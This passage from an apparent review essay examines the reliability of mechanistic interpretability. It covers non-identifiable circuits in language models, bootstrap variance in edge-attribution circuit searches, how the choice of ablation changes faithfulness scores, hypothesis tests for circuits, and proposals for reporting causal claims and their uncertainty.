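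Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are not backups, because all of them are active during normal operation. Their main test does not establish this. It isolates each circuit by setting more than 95% of the network's edges to zero, and a backup might also take over then. The test shows that each circuit can do the task, but it doesn't measure how much the circuit contributes when the whole network is running.

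### Small groups of neurons that change an answer

In another common experiment, researchers change a group of neurons and check whether the model's answer changes. When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary and whether other neurons could do the same.

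The experiment used three smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In this example, the answer counted as flipped if the model now preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Across the three models, the answer flipped in 28 of 32 cases, but never when the 12 neurons were chosen at random.

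A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. The smallest subset that flipped the answer contained between one and eight neurons. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it:

| Model | Questions flipped by the full group | With separate flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

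Overdetermination can produce this pattern. In the two-pathway network with an input of 0, for example, setting either A or B to 1 also flips the output. Simple addition can produce it too. Let the margin be the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and the alternative, and suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers it by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 contain three non-overlapping subsets that can each flip it. If the margin is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight drawn from 12 must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

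Yavuz's measurements fit this account. The effect of a subset was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Separate flipping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at the data. Yavuz also tested the separate subsets only by comparing scores, without checking what the models wrote. On the *Lion King* question, the four small subsets that did make Qwen3-1.7B write "Simba" all included the same two neurons.

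The results therefore show that the 12 selected neurons are rarely all necessary, but not that the models contain several complete mechanisms. They also cover only these neurons at the last word of the question, so a model could have alternatives elsewhere.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons with many effective subsets may still have little to do with the content of the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On 8 of 10 questions, separate subsets each achieved at least half of the group's effect. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on a steady signal from these neurons, with no sign that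 the signal carried information about any particular city.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task with five Pythia models. Each model reads a series of unrelated words, then sees the first five again and must produce the word that followed them. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency ranges, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They extracted three circuits per model for each of these five conditions, 75 in total.

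The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different edges from those for common words, but these differences don't show that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. Edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also improved copying in the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping activations between words of different frequencies also indicated that the models represent them interchangeably. Even repeated extractions from the same frequency range gave different edges.

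Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components in six of these networks. In those six, the method detected differences in both the edges and their function. This makes the negative result for Pythia credible, although the tests could miss very small differences in accuracy, and differences at individual word positions or in features inside a component.

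These 75 circuits are best described as a shared core with varying extra edges, so most are not rival explanations. The shared core is the stronger evidence for this, because working equally well on every kind of input would not have been enough. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} also work on every input, but they share no nodes and make different predictions about interventions.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat different mechanisms as one because they serve the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of a task can have little overlap and reproduce the network's behavior poorly on each other's examples. A single faithful circuit for the whole task may therefore combine several mechanisms. The paper's method first groups examples that the network seems to process similarly,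 then looks for a circuit for each group.

The overlap between two circuits also depends on whether they are made of whole components or single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that component circuits are consistent across examples of a task, but that circuits for different tasks also consist largely of the same MLP blocks. A large overlap between components is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The paper also reports that neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary from example to example. Two circuits with few neurons in common are therefore only weak evidence that the mechanisms differ.

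A more direct test is to intervene on the full network and compare the result with what each circuit implies, as in the two-pathway example. If Chen and colleagues' 1,158-edge circuit is a complete explanation, changing the 1,193 edges found only in the other circuit should not affect which name GPT-2 gives the higher probability. A researcher could replace the values on those edges with values from another sentence and leave the rest of the network running. If the higher-probability name changes, the 1,158-edge circuit is incomplete, even though it solves the task perfectly in isolation.

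## Circuits as statistical estimates: variance and analysis choices

Even if a network has a single best circuit, two searches may return different circuits, because each search uses a limited sample of prompts and depends on the researcher's settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a circuit as an estimate and measure how much it changes when they repeat the search.

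### What a circuit search estimates

Many automated searches begin by scoring every edge. For example, if a prompt opens with Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 should continue it with "Mary". Researchers pair this prompt with a corrupted one in which the second "John" becomes "Sally", so that neither "Mary" nor "John" is clearly right. They then run the network on the original prompt but give one edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt. The edge's score S is the resulting change in a measure of the output, such as the gap between the network's scores for "Mary" and "John".

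The score differs from prompt to prompt. The estimand is its average over all prompt pairs of this kind,

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)],

where e is the edge, x the original prompt and x′ the corrupted one. The researcher estimates this by averaging over a sample of pairs, and a selection rule turns the averages into a circuit. Another sample would give another estimate of the same μ_e, whereas corrupting the prompts in a different way changes μ_e itself.

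Méloux and colleagues found that, for individual edges in GPT-2, the standard deviation of the score across prompts was often about half the mean. With a faster, approximate scoring method, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts makes the error ten times smaller, which may be precise enough for a single edge. But the selection rule ranks thousands of edges, and small errors determine which edges near the cutoff are included.

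### Scoring all the edges together

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one separately on every prompt takes a lot of computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the scores together using gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with integrated gradients, the averaging technique also used for saliency maps. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

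1. Run the network on the original and the corrupted prompt, and record the output of every component u as z_u and z′_u.
2. Blend the embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, from one-fifth original to fully original.
3. For each blend k, compute the gradient g_k of the loss with respect to the input of every component v. The loss is the output measure with its sign reversed, so it rises as performance falls.
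4. Score the edge from u to v as (z′_u − z_u) · (g_1 + … + g_5)/5, and average the scores over all prompt pairs.
5. Add edges one at a time, favoring those with the largest absolute scores, until the circuit reaches the chosen size. Then remove any component with no remaining connection leading in or out.
6. Run the circuit with corrupted values on all other edges, and compute its faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full network's performance on the original and corrupted prompts.

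The blending solves a problem with flat gradients. Suppose the loss is 2 − z when an edge's value z is below 2, and 0 otherwise. The value is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 2. Plain EAP uses only the gradient at 3, which is 0, so it gives the edge a score of 0. If the edge's value also moves in five equal steps, EAP-IG uses the gradients at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, which are −1, −1, −1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average of −0.6 by the change of −3 gives a score of 1.8, close to the true increase of 2.

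On six tasks with GPT-2, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one without being faithful, so measuring overlap cannot replace testing what a circuit does.

### A bootstrap with four edges

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples when the researcher has only one sample. The researcher draws new datasets of the same size from the existing one with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all, and then repeats the whole analysis on each one.

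Suppose that a search uses three prompts and picks the two edges with the highest average scores. Three prompts allow 27 equally likely resamples, few enough to work through them all:

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9.0 | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| B | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4.3 | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| C | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4.0 | 10 of 27 (37%) |
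| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 of 27 (0%) |

The original data give the circuit {A, B}. If a resample contains prompt 2 twice, C ranks above B and the circuit becomes {A, C}. The published circuit would treat A and B alike, although only A's inclusion is stable under resampling.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Here {A, B} and {A, C} share one edge out of three, so their index is 0.33. The average over all pairs of resamples is 0.69.

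Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the edges that most runs select. In this example, the rule would keep A and B but drop C, even though C is almost as good as B, so the selection frequencies are also worth reporting.

### How much real circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues ran 100 bootstrap resamples with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification (the task with the names), subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which a model continues "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The average Jaccard indices for eight combinations were:

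| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The perfect score calls for caution. The paper reports that the same circuits show no divergence from GPT-2's output probabilities but give different answers from GPT-2 on 8% of prompts, and these two results are hard to reconcile.

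Many of the Llama circuits were also poor. On the names and agreement tasks, they disagreed with the full model on 66% to 80% of prompts. Their instability shows that the search works badly at these settings, but it is not evidence that Llama has many good circuits. GPT-2's circuits for the names task are more informative, because they disagreed with the full model on only 11% of prompts and still varied considerably.

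Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. For the five combinations tested with all three procedures, the average overlap was 0.43 with the bootstrap, 0.75 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But new datasets also contain sampling noise, and circuits from new datasets of the same size should vary about as much as under the bootstrap. The error rates differed too, with Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for the names task having an error of 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets. Some other difference between the procedures, such as the number of prompts, may therefore explain part of the gap in overlap.

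Changing the search settings on fixed data also had large effects. On Greater-Than, six of seven settings for the instruction-trained Llama gave circuits with nearly the same error, 19% or 20%. One of these circuits had 10 edges and another had 28, and their reported Jaccard index of 0.086 means they shared only three edges. The index can exaggerate disagreement when circuits differ in size. A 16-edge circuit lay entirely inside the 28-edge one, but their index was only 0.57.

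Méloux and colleagues ran 330 circuit searches for GPT-2 on the Greater-Than task, varying several settings at once. Between them, the searches selected only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. About half of these edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The most common edge, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 91.5%. GPT-2 therefore seems to have a small set of edges that most searches find, and many others whose selection depends on the settings.

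Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap between circuits and the variation in circuit error under at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively propose a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations, only GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement reaches that threshold. They also advise researchers to justify their settings, disclose when a circuit appears under only one setting, and vary the strength of the corruption. In GPT-2, changing the strength of the random noise added to the embeddings changed which edges the search selected.

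### What more data can settle

In the four-edge example, B's true average could be a third of a point higher than C's. If the three prompts represent equally common types, a search with 100 prompts would pick B about 76% of the time, and one with 1,000 prompts would pick it about 99% of the time. The uncertainty shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of prompts, so even a small difference becomes clear with enough of them.

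Suppose that C scores 4 instead of 3 on the third type of prompt, so that B and C have the same true average of 4.3. More prompts bring both estimates closer to that value, but repeated searches still select each circuit about half the time, whether the researcher uses a hundred prompts or a million. To choose between B and C, the researcher would need another kind of evidence, such as a different intervention.

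The bootstrap can also miss a tie. If B and C had identical scores on every prompt, software that breaks ties by list order would choose B in every resample, and the circuit would look stable. Similarly, ablating either node of the two-pathway network on its own changes nothing, so a search that scores nodes this way leaves both out in every resample.

Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it. For GPT-2, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters. This would happen if the search alternated between a few distinct circuits, but a few edges near the cutoff could produce the same pattern.

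### The ablation is part of the question

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the score of a fixed circuit depends heavily on how researchers test it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single connections, what values they substituted, and whether they ablated at every word.

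Kevin Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit for the names task by hand in GPT-2. In the original measurement, it recovered 87% of the model's gap between the right and wrong names, but other reasonable methods gave figures above 100% or below zero. Even the order of averaging changes the figure. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

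Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem with the choice of how much of the network to leave running. Keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues also examined tiny transformers compiled from a known program. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the position of each character. Setting this edge to zero destroys the position information, while replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt. The circuit must therefore include the edge only under the first ablation. Three search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once the definition of "correct" used the same kind of ablation as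 the search. Miller and colleagues concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits has higher faithfulness, measured by how closely a circuit matches the full model's output probabilities. To determine which circuit was better, they ran both on new prompts, with the excluded edges set to values from other prompts. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the full model's answer or, for the Greater-Than task, a year later than the starting one. Among circuits from four search methods, the worse circuit had higher faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

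Some of these reversals may reflect noise, since each score used only 100 prompts, and matching probabilities is a different goal from giving the right answers. The choice of ablation can matter much more. Among altered versions of a published Greater-Than circuit, the faithfulness score favored the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when both measures used values from other prompts. When the faithfulness test used zeros, it favored the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, and in those cases that circuit gave a later year 25.5 percentage points less often on average. Because this comparison judges one kind of ablation by another, it cannot show which is right, but it shows that circuits selected with one method may do badly under another.

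### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests for a finished circuit. They keep the trained weights and usually vary the circuit, whereas a randomization test varies the weights. An ideal circuit, in their view, performs the task as well as the full network, contains everything the network needs for the task, and has no unnecessary edges. They turned these criteria into five tests:

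| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference for comparison | Passing means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40–60% of prompts | A binomial distribution | Keeping the null |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The same scores, randomly re-paired | Keeping the null |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than 90% of irrelevant edges | Edges from random paths added to the circuit | Keeping the null |
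| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Random circuits of a chosen size | Rejecting the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Random circuits from the whole network or from outside the circuit | Rejecting the null |

For sufficiency and partial necessity, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, and the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them at the 0.05 level. A circuit passes the other three tests when the data show no clear problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of a difference, so it would fail a circuit that scored very slightly lower on every prompt.

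They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. The compiled circuits passed all three strict tests (equivalence, independence and minimality). Of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed independence and minimality. The circuits for the names task and Greater-Than failed all three. The paper is inconsistent about the circuit that completes Python function documentation. The main results list it as minimal, but fewer than half its edges were significant according to an appendix. No discovered circuit was equivalent to its network. The names circuit came closest, outscoring GPT-2 on 24% of prompts.

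The discovered circuits did much better when compared with random ones. Those for the names task and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network. However, a large random circuit can easily miss something essential, which makes this result less impressive. If it kept each edge with 90% probability, it would keep all of 50 necessary edges only about 0.5% of the time.

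Removing a discovered circuit did significantly more damage than removing random edges from elsewhere in the network. For the names task and Greater-Than, though, it also did more damage than removing the entire network, when removal meant substituting values from corrupted prompts. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. They could also delete about 20% of the edges from the names circuit and about half from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

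These tests help establish whether a particular circuit is better than an arbitrary part of the network. They take the circuit as given, so they don't show whether another search would have found a different circuit that passes equally well.

### Seven choices and a regulatory statement

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues cite a 2020 brain-imaging study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, in which different research groups analyzed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. *Explanation Multiplicity* makes a similar comparison for circuits, using software to run every combination of a set of analysis choices.

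The study tests combinations of seven analysis choices for GPT-2 small on the names task: the scoring objective, the ablation method, the way of corrupting prompts, the faithfulness metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed that picks the prompts. Every option comes from a published implementation. All runs with one scoring objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and 8,279 had no circuit that met the threshold.

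A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. The statement says whether the behavior depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. This flip rate is approximately

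1 − Σ p²,

where p is the share of combinations that give each statement. The most common one, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, and "late layers, sparse" had 28.5%. The study proposes that a statement is fit to file only if its share reaches a level set in advance, and even its most lenient level was 80%.

Standardizing the faithfulness metric, the most influential choice, reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. Standardizing the seed hardly changed the rate, so nearly all the disagreement came from the method rather than the sample of prompts, and more data would do little to reduce it.

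The grid gives every combination equal weight, including ones that few people would choose, so the 73.2% figure is not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. One metric also accounted for 52% of the surviving circuits, instead of the planned 25%, because it almost never failed the threshold. Much of the disagreement is about size, since about two-thirds of the circuits had either 10 edges or at least 5,000. Disagreement about where in the network a behavior takes place was still high, with a flip rate of 27.1% when the statement named only the layers and the comparison held circuit size fixed. The corresponding rate for random circuits was 38.2%.

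The circuits themselves had little in common. The median pair shared 4% of its edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues had found that circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation, so *Explanation Multiplicity* also checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits that were each right 72% of the time would agree on 59.7% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

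κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.015, so the study concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

This is a fair conclusion about the whole collection, but many of its circuits could hardly do the task. A third had only 10 edges and were about 51% accurate, close to guessing between two names. At the most accurate sizes, the circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Kappa was low there too, which means only that their few mistakes seldom coincided. The low kappa therefore doesn't contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits all came from one search method. A test of whether accurate circuits are interchangeable would have to exclude those that fail the task and compare the rest under interventions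 as well as on ordinary prompts.

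## Whether the failures share one cause, and what researchers should report

Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability is the root cause of most of these failures. But the revised version of their paper sorts the failures into four kinds, which is hard to reconcile with a single cause.

### Four kinds of failure

Recall that L(e) is an explanation's expected error over the chosen causal queries. If e* is the best explanation the researcher would accept and ê is the one the method returns, then

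L(ê) = L(e*) + [L(ê) − L(e*)].

The four kinds of failure are:

- **Estimation error:** limited data or an imperfect search yields an explanation worse than the best one, so the bracketed term is large.
- **Poorly fitting class:** even the best admissible explanation predicts badly, so L(e*) is large. Statisticians call this misspecification.
- **Non-identifiability:** several different explanations share the lowest error.
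- **Mismatch:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another.

Suppose a circuit disagrees with its network on 8% of queries, and the best circuit of the permitted size disagrees on 5%. More data can remove at most three percentage points of error. Getting below 5% requires a different kind of explanation, such as a larger circuit. Researchers can't use the formula to detect that three circuits tie at 5%, because it contains only errors. They also can't use it to detect a mismatch between the queries and the claim in the paper's abstract, since an explanation can answer every query correctly and still not support that claim.

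Here is how the main cases fit this scheme:

| Case | Kind of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Active voxels in the dead salmon | Estimation error | Correct for the number of tests |
| Probes that read sentiment from a random BERT | Mismatch | Compare with random networks |
| Saliency maps that look the same after randomization | Mismatch | Compare with random networks |
| Good descriptions of SAE features in random transformers | Mismatch | Add measures that training affects, such as token entropy |
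| SAE features that change with the seed | Non-identifiability, perhaps estimation error | Train several SAEs and report the stable features |
| Flexible maps that align an algorithm with a random network | Non-identifiability and mismatch | Restrict the map and test it on new names |
| A neuron with three levels but only two permitted values | Poorly fitting class and non-identifiability | Permit three values |
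| Two GPT-2 circuits with little overlap | Non-identifiability | Intervene on the edges that differ |
| Circuits that change under the bootstrap | Estimation error, sometimes non-identifiability | Use more prompts, then look for ties |
| Circuit scores that depend on the ablation | Mismatch | Make the ablation part of the claim |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Méloux and colleagues trace the problems of probes and sparse autoencoders mainly to underspecification, a form of non-identifiability.

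Fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. Allowing more complex explanations improves the fit but creates more ties, as the flexible alignment maps did. Restricting the class reduces ties but worsens the fit. Méloux and colleagues also want explanations that people can follow, and they cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. Explanations that small may fit a large network badly. Adding queries can break ties, but each new query needs its own data.

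### The root-cause argument

The argument for a single cause has four steps:

1. An interpretability method searches a class of explanations for one that fits the evidence.
2. For most common questions, many incompatible explanations fit equally well. Observing a network leaves its mechanism open, and redundant pathways cause ties even when researchers intervene.
3. The explanation that the method returns then depends on incidental choices, such as the dataset, the settings and the random seed. The tied explanations can also diverge on new data, and a larger class contains more spurious explanations that happen to fit.
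4. Non-identifiability therefore explains why results are unstable, generalize poorly and include false discoveries. Researchers overlook this because they rarely report uncertainty.

The second step is well supported for circuits and for flexible alignment maps, although many of the counted ties are near-duplicates. The fourth step does not follow from the third. Ties make results unstable, but so do small samples, and switching to another ablation changes the question. The point about larger classes describes overfitting, which can happen even when unlimited data would single out one answer.

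A mismatch between what a method measures and what researchers conclude from it is enough to produce a dead-salmon artifact, even when the method has only one possible answer. For example, a linear probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution, and researchers can estimate its accuracy on all film reviews to within a few points from a thousand of them. The probe still beats guessing on a BERT with random weights, and anyone who concludes that the network learned about sentiment is still wrong. The same goes for a gradient saliency map, which software can calculate exactly.

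A defender could reply that the real question was whether the network had learned about sentiment. The answer is not identifiable from a probe's accuracy, because a trained network and a random one may get the same score. Méloux and colleagues reason this way about causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given component. They write that the size of the effect is identifiable, but the claim that the mechanism is located in that component is not.

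This reply saves the single cause only by applying "non-identifiable" to every claim that goes beyond its evidence. The term is then too broad to help a researcher decide what to do. Distinguishing between two tied circuits requires another intervention, while the probe result needs a random-network baseline or a more modest claim.

In the first version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues wrote that the documented issues "can be understood as problems of non-identifiability". In the revised version, they say this only of "many of the issues" and list the other three kinds of failure alongside non-identifiability, although their conclusion still refers to a common root cause. The list of four kinds has better support than the claim of a common cause.

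### Better methods instead of statistics

Some researchers blame the failures on immature methods. Wu and colleagues, for example, attributed the interpretability illusions that Makelov and colleagues reported to how the directions in that work were trained and evaluated. Several failures shrank when researchers improved a method, such as by replacing flexible maps with linear ones. If that continues, better methods may help the field more than confidence intervals would.

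*Certified Circuits* (2026) shows what better tools can do. Its method repeats a circuit search on many copies of the dataset, each with some examples randomly deleted, and leaves out any component on which the searches don't clearly agree. The resulting circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset.

But the guarantee covers only changes to the dataset. Like the bootstrap, the method can miss an exact tie and certify whichever circuit the software picks. The paper warns that readers might mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the network's behavior. Méloux and colleagues add that redundant pathways can cause ties even when the method is correct. Researchers also need statistical tests to tell whether a new method is better than an old one.

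### Realism about one algorithm

Realists believe that a trained network runs one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. They reason that a network is a fixed calculation and that every weight and activation can be inspected, so ties may show only that nobody has run the right test yet. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* offers an analogy that suits this view. Two iron filings, one of them magnetized, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference that already existed between them.

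The Pythia results also seem to support the realist's view, because circuits with different edges shared a core that accounted for most of their effect. But Bayat Makou and colleagues take their findings as a sign that non-identifiability extends beyond toy networks, to models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They also cite work on language models that reason step by step, in which several pathways contribute the same answer at once, each drawing on a different part of the text.

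Méloux and colleagues reply that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right description depends on what someone wants to know. But once a researcher has fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure, which explanation is best is an objective fact about the network. They therefore accept much of the realist's position, but deny that the network determines which question to ask. The complete list of weights is an exact account of the algorithm, but nobody can understand it, and any shorter account has to leave something out.

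A realist can accept all this and say that the algorithm includes its redundant pathways. That seems right, but it gives researchers a reason to keep looking for other circuits after they find one that works.

### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they don't usually give up. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose choosing between explanations by their virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They motivate this with two studies that explained how a network performs the same algorithmic task but arrived at incompatible mechanisms.

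They consider three virtues the most important for choosing: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that nobody had when they came up with it. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity. If both terms are in bits, an amendment that adds 10 bits of complexity must make the data more than 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable to be worth making.

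By this standard, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find sparse autoencoders questionable. Some of their features hardly affect the network's output, so they act as free parameters, and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary of features without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs higher. These use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, and a better explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

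Simplicity is the proposal's weak point. Researchers can measure it by the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on a measure. In the network with two redundant pathways, ranking circuits by simplicity even puts those that omit a node above the one that answers every query correctly.

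Fruitfulness is more useful because it can include tests that researchers seek out to refute an explanation, such as setting the omitted node to 1. Méloux and colleagues recommend the same remedy for ties, so the two proposals are more similar than they appear.

### Explanations as descriptive statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) avoids the problem of ties by treating explanations as summary statistics. A saliency map or a probe reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as a mean reduces a dataset to one. On this view, an explanation doesn't have to reveal the function's mechanism any more than a mean has to reveal how the data were generated.

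Bordt and colleagues judge a statistic by whether it has an interpretation, meaning a clear relationship to a question that people actually ask. A counterfactual explanation has one because it tells a rejected loan applicant what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Most methods that score the importance of each input feature lack one, and they disagree so much with one another that they can't all be measuring the same intuitive idea of importance. Bordt and colleagues doubt that benchmarks will fix this. They compare it to running a benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median is better at interpreting distributions, which would be absurd.

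This is a good answer for anyone willing to give up claims about mechanism. Most mechanistic interpretability researchers aren't, although Bordt and colleagues think their argument applies to that field too. The main remaining danger is a mismatch between what a quantity measures and what people take it to mean. Bordt and colleagues give the example of the p-value, which scientists often misread despite its exact definition. A probe's accuracy on the random BERT is just as easy to misread.

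### Judging explanations by their use

If an explanation works, it may not matter whether it is the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists some successes: concepts extracted from a network have helped chess grandmasters improve, and researchers have made language models refuse requests by adding a direction to the models' activations. In a recent approach called pragmatic interpretability, researchers try to improve their performance on measurable tasks and worry less about understanding the network. Méloux and colleagues sympathize with this approach because they also value explanations for prediction and control.

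The difficulty is that success on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal to separate three kinds of evidence:

- If activations predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is readable from that layer. The layer may still not compute it.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the change works under the tested conditions. It may fail against new ways of tricking the model.
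- If a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request, this holds for that run only.

Suppose an engineer removes pathway A to stop a dangerous behavior, but pathway B produces the same behavior on prompts that nobody tested. The benchmark will show complete success. Practical tests are good enough when people will use a tool under the conditions they tested, but in safety work the untested conditions are often the ones that matter.

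### What the proposals ask researchers to report

In outline, Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to do the following:

- State the task, meaning the queries, the admissible explanations and the error measure.
- Compare the result with null models, and name the kind of null model.
- Report uncertainty as a range of explanations or a probability distribution over them.
- Report all tied explanations, or add queries that separate them.
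- Keep the claim within what the measurements support.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) borrow a similar rule from econometrics. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy behind the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For circuits, the assumptions include that the circuit covers every causal pathway, that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the chosen score reflects the behavior in question.

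Unstated assumptions can fail without anybody noticing. Lin and Liu point to a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Earlier papers had relied on SAEs finding a network's true set of features, but had not listed this as an assumption.

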